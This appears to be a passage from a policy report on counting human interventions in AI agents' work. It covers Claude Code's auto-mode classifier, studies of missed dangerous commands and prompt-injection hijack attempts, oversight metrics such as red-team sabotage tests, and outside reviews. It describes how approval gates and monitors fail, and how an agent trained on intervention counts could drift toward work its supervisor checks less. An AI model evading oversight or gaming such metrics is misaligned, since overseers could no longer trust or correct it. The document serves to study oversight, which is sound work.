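The 17% figure is the most important of these and the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

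#### What happens to the count

Suppose the engineer's agent proposes 200 commands in an eight-hour day, one of them dangerous. If she approves each command herself, she intervenes 200 times, or once every 2.4 minutes. In auto mode, the classifier wrongly blocks about one harmless command and probably stops the dangerous one. The agent finds another way in both cases, so she may not intervene all day, even though the model and the 200 commands it proposed are the same.

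Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Average approvals per session should therefore drop steeply over those months for reasons unrelated to reliability. Counting the classifier's blocks would capture some of what the count of human interventions now misses. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block.

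#### Whether the classifier is a better supervisor

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had allowed, the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both.

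The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the older research on complacency. However, the testers were doing an exercise and had no code of their own to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, although small choices in the study's design would be unlikely to produce a gap this large.

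Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a language model judged the harm, and the two groups may have been flagged for different reasons. If the systems flagged more trivial events in auto mode, the 2.4% figure would be lower even if serious harm were just as common.

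In another test, an outside firm made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's recent models without auto mode, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

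*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests that left it unclear exactly what the agent was allowed to touch, such as cancelling "my stale job" when several similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because its classifier doesn't check file edits, which made up over a third of all the agent's actions. The classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that it did check. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests at the edge of what a user had authorised.

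They tested the April version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier and found harm in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% without approvals.

### Whether to minimize interventions

The best argument for fewer interventions is that people have limited attention, and reviewing every request is a poor use of it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she has to answer about 7,400 requests to stop one dangerous command. That takes about ten hours at five seconds each. If the classifier is already running, she adds only the dangerous commands that it misses and she catches, which were six of 1,053 for the testers. At that rate, she has to answer about 175,000 requests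 to stop one, which takes over 240 hours.

Needless requests also make the useful ones less effective. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Many of the plan rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors, but people evidently do think about a request when it is rare and concerns something they care about. Tiresome prompts also lead people to remove the protection altogether, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A planner that avoids needless approvals, like the one Kolluri and colleagues tested, could save attention for the decisions that need it.

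Fatigue also weakens the agent's reason to ask. In the off-switch example, waiting for a perfect supervisor gained the robot 4 points. Waiting for a supervisor who allows every good action but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones gains it about 0.5 points, so the robot should ask her only if asking loses it fewer points than that.

The case against reducing interventions is strongest where an error would be severe or permanent. Anthropic writes that its auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and recommends that users check important changes to live infrastructure themselves. The classifier has a higher average catch rate, but a person may know things that aren't in the transcript, such as that a colleague is using the database this afternoon. People who rarely step in may also know too little about the work to intervene well when they have to.

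Minimizing the number of interventions is also different from minimizing needless ones. A company that rewards its developers for a lower count gives them a reason to penalize questions more heavily, choose easier tasks or let the agent take more actions without approval, all of which are quicker than making the agent better. Developers who want agents that ask at the right times would do better to train them to minimize the combined loss from errors and interruptions.

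Using the count as an agent's training reward is even riskier. An agent penalised for each intervention gets the same reward whether it avoids a mistake or makes one that nobody sees. Because training reinforces whatever led to fewer interventions, the agent may start working in ways that its supervisor checks less often, even without any plan to deceive her. Interventions would then become rarer as errors became harder to find. Only a check that doesn't depend on the supervisor, such as planted errors or a later review of the finished work, would show whether the agent was making fewer errors.

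## Proposals to track interventions, and who would check them

Several groups want AI companies to track how closely people still direct and check AI agents, but hardly any propose counting interventions. Most of the proposals concern agents that do AI research inside the companies that build them, where outsiders can't see the work.

### Measuring oversight of AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and non-profit groups to collect. Their main concern about oversight is what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. An intervention rate can't measure this gap, since it also falls when people supervise less. Seven of the metrics bear directly on oversight or human involvement:

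| Metric | What the company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests | How often its monitoring catches an AI that it has told to sabotage research | The AI might never try this unprompted |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as starting a training run, and how people oversaw it | Staff may understate the AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Time doesn't show mental effort |
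| Retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Companies may define defects differently |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by an AI to undermine real research work | The AI may hide them |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Permission lists | What AI may do, and what approval each action needs | Approval may be a formality |

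Red-team tests resemble planting errors in an agent's work, but they test a company's whole monitoring system instead of one supervisor. They measure only how often that system detects deliberate sabotage.

Staff would fill in a short survey for each high-stakes decision. One of the answers is that AI "made recommendations that were adopted without significant modification". The share of decisions with this answer is close to the inverse of an intervention rate, but it doesn't show whether staff thought about the recommendations before adopting them.

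Time tracking would include the hours people spend reading and watching their agents' work, which a count of interventions leaves out. Suppose a researcher corrects her agents five times a day in both January and June, but the time she spends reading their work rises from one hour to three because they produce more. Her intervention count would not reflect the extra two hours. Chan and colleagues suggest using software that classifies what is on each researcher's screen, and acknowledge that employees may object.

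The retrospectives would measure how many defects reviewers miss, which is the most obvious gap in intervention counts. For random samples of code changes, data analyses and training logs, a company would record who reviewed the work, how severe each defect was and when somebody found it. Suppose reviewers send back 30 AI-written changes in one quarter, and four others turn out to be faulty after release. In the next quarter they send back 15, and 12 others turn out to be faulty. The number of interventions has halved, but the share of known defects that got past review has risen from 12% to 44%. Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take the most effort of the oversight metrics, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in work such as a scientific paper.

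A rising number of subversion incidents is hard to interpret, because it could mean worse behaviour or better detection. Headcount and permission lists are most useful as context for the other figures. If a team shrinks from 20 people to 10 while running the same number of agents, each person has twice as much to supervise, which could explain a fall in interventions. A dated permission list would show when a company stopped requiring approval for an action, so that nobody mistakes any resulting drop in interventions for an improvement in the agent.

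Another of the 14 metrics could show whether interventions help. It compares AI working alone, people working alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. If people in the mixed teams mainly oversee the AI, and those teams do better than the AI alone, the oversight still improves the work.

#### Who would receive the figures

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the decision survey, time tracking and permission lists, the easiest oversight metrics to collect. Governments would set up confidential reporting of measures such as high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents, possibly as industry-wide totals. Non-profit groups would build the time-tracking software and design the surveys.

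Industry totals protect trade secrets but can hide which company most needs attention. If three companies each report two subversion incidents and a fourth reports 34, the published total is 40, and readers can't tell that most of the incidents came from one company.

### An intervention rate as one indicator among many

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, come closest to proposing an intervention rate. They wrote the report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. One of their indicators is the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, which they suggest measuring partly by "the frequency of human review or intervention on various tasks".

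Review and intervention need separate counts. An engineer who reads ten code changes and rejects one has reviewed ten times and intervened once. If she rejects none the following month, that is stronger evidence of the agent's reliability if she read ten changes than if she read two.

Toner and colleagues mark this indicator as especially valuable, but not as especially feasible to collect now. Companies may measure it inconsistently or consider it a trade secret, and it shows automation only after the fact. They also doubt that new data would settle the main disagreement at the workshop, over whether automating AI research will speed up progress or run into bottlenecks. People who expect rapid progress would take a falling intervention rate as evidence that agents were taking over research. Sceptics could reply that companies had automated only the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.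 Separate rates for routine coding and open-ended research would at least show which tasks the fall came from.

The workshop didn't settle on firm recommendations, but Toner and colleagues describe several ways to disclose such indicators. Companies could give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public. In the United States, they could disclose these figures voluntarily through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already works with AI companies, or the government could use the Defense Production Act to require disclosure. Whistleblower protections would help employees report published figures they knew were wrong.

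Some participants with government experience praised AI companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues caution that a strict legal duty could give the companies' lawyers more say over what they disclose, and that a law could require measures that soon become outdated. The gap in California's mileage data, which the state never closed, supports this worry. However, informal sharing does not let the public check what companies disclose.

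### Deciding when an agent may work alone

Rabanser and colleagues want companies to use reliability measurements when they decide where to deploy an agent. A company could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to real work, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. The requirements would be stricter for agents whose work takes effect without human review. They also suggest a shared database of agent failures, modelled on aviation's database of safety reports, that records the cause, severity and conditions of each failure in a standard format.

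An intervention rate would make a poor threshold for this decision. A team that had to stay below one intervention per 20 tasks could do so by watching less closely. It couldn't raise a consistency score that way, because that score comes from running the same tasks repeatedly without a supervisor. The rate also can't be measured once the agent works alone, since nobody is there to intervene. Interventions from the pilot are still useful evidence if somebody later checks what the supervisors missed.

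Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could game their metrics too, or deploy an agent too early based on good scores alone. They intend the scores to complement human oversight, sandboxed testing and monitoring.

### Whether rules should require approvals

Instead of measuring interventions, a regulator could require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular forms of interaction like this. Experienced users tend to switch from approving actions to watching the agent, so Anthropic expects such a rule to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

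The argument is strong for coding agents that propose hundreds of commands a day, particularly since the testers in Anthropic's later study let most of the dangerous ones through. It is weaker elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release, while checking work in some other fields takes as much expertise as doing it. A pharmacist who approves 20 prescriptions a day also has far more time for each than an engineer who approves 200 commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since its agents are more convenient when they need fewer approvals.

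Anthropic's alternative would be harder to enforce. An inspector can search a log for an approval before each payment, but she can't tell from the log whether someone was able to intervene. She would have to find out what the supervisor sees, how many agents he watches and how quickly he can stop one. A supervisor who looks at the screen every ten minutes isn't in a position to stop an agent that can delete a database in five seconds. The inspector could test the supervision by having the agent attempt a harmless imitation of a dangerous action and recording whether anyone stopped it in time.

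Requiring companies to report interventions wouldn't dictate how people supervise agents, so Anthropic's objection doesn't directly apply. But the requirement could still affect supervision if customers or regulators treated a high count as a failure, because companies might then remove approvals to lower it.

Anthropic can't count interventions per task for agents that other companies build on its models, so a reporting rule would also need to cover those companies or their customers.

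### What the law requires

Neither Toner and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues identify a law or code that requires AI companies to report how often people intervene in an agent's work. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, do little to reveal such indicators. They add that the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

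SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, as Chan and colleagues point out. These descriptions need not include a count of human interventions.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Neither paper discusses Illinois, so the question remains open there. The nearest existing requirement is in California, which still makes self-driving car companies report takeovers that follow a system failure.

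### What an outside reviewer can find

AI companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate how much they have automated, for fear that governments would intervene. Companies could have reasons to misreport intervention counts in either direction, since a low count helps to sell an agent and a high one may reassure a regulator that people are still in control.

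METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside reader can find, although it concerns a staff survey and not a count of interventions. Anthropic had claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to measure, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

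METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as fifteen who thought it was zero.
- Five people initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.
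- The survey's title and wording could have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it received only summaries of the follow-ups. Questioning only the people whose answers implied more risk could still bias the result. A company would introduce the same bias if it re-examined every logged intervention and deleted the unnecessary ones, but never looked for errors its supervisors had missed.

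METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports, months after release, that the model had automated any key field of research. Outside evidence can therefore support a company's conclusion even when the company's own figures don't. METR also recommended a larger survey, neutral wording, an answer option for chances below 1%, and more detail on how long participants had used the model.

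Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants future companies to be able to redact sensitive details but not block a whole review. The review took about two months, from its official start on 6 March to its publication on 8 May, and METR published it with a note that its conclusions didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. An outside check of a monthly intervention rate would need to be much quicker.

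#### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviewers can also examine several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they use internally. METR covered the same four weeks at each company and stated whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. Comparable intervention counts would also need a shared time period and a statement about redactions.

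Such reviews still depend on somebody asking for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could take a random sample of an agent's raw logs and count the interventions herself. If the company had left one intervention in ten out of its count, a sample containing 30 interventions would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. She could also plant errors and check how staff labelled each intervention.

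Checking a company's intervention records would work only if the checker could choose the logs herself and publish a disagreement without the company's permission. She would still miss corrections that people made outside the logged system, for example by quietly fixing a file the next day.

### A sample report for one month

A record that outsiders could check would include what counts as an intervention, how much and what kind of work the agent did, which version did it, what the supervisors' job was, and which errors were found later. The two tables below illustrate such a report for a coding agent, with invented entries. They draw on Chan and colleagues' time tracking, retrospectives and permission lists, and on METR's advice to describe the people behind the figures.

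| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Agent | One model version, with the same instructions and tools from 1 to 30 June |
| Work covered | Every task that staff started in June, including failed and abandoned ones |
| Intervention | Any approval, refusal, answer, correction, change of goal or takeover by a person |
| Response to an error | An intervention after a mistake that the agent could have avoided with the information it had |
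| Permissions | The agent may read and edit files freely, but irreversible actions need a person's approval |
| Supervisors | 12 engineers, each running up to three agents at once |
| Late error | An error that somebody finds after the task ends, but within 30 days |

| Count (invented) | Short tasks (up to an hour of human work) | Long tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Agent running time (hours) | 100 | 150 | 250 |
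| Responses to errors | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Other interventions | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Staff time spent supervising (hours) | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| Irreversible actions | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Irreversible actions that a person approved | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Late errors | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Severe late errors | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

People intervened 380 times, or about once every 40 minutes of running time. If only responses to errors count, they intervened once every three hours. A company could truthfully advertise either number, but readers of this report could see how each was calculated.

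The row for planted errors can be used to estimate how many errors nobody has found. Supervisors caught 40% of the planted errors in long tasks, so the 50 real errors they responded to suggest a total of about 125. Late review found another 30, which leaves about 45 undiscovered. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true number could be anywhere from none to about 180. The company could narrow the range by planting more.

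The report also shows six irreversible actions that required approval under the permissions but did not get it. Chan and colleagues warn that documented permissions may not match practice, and a permission list alone would not have revealed these six actions. An evaluator would probably examine them and the two severe late errors first.

The company couldn't complete the report until 30 July, when the 30-day limit for the last tasks runs out. It could publish the interventions in early July, mark the late errors as provisional, and update them at the end of the month.
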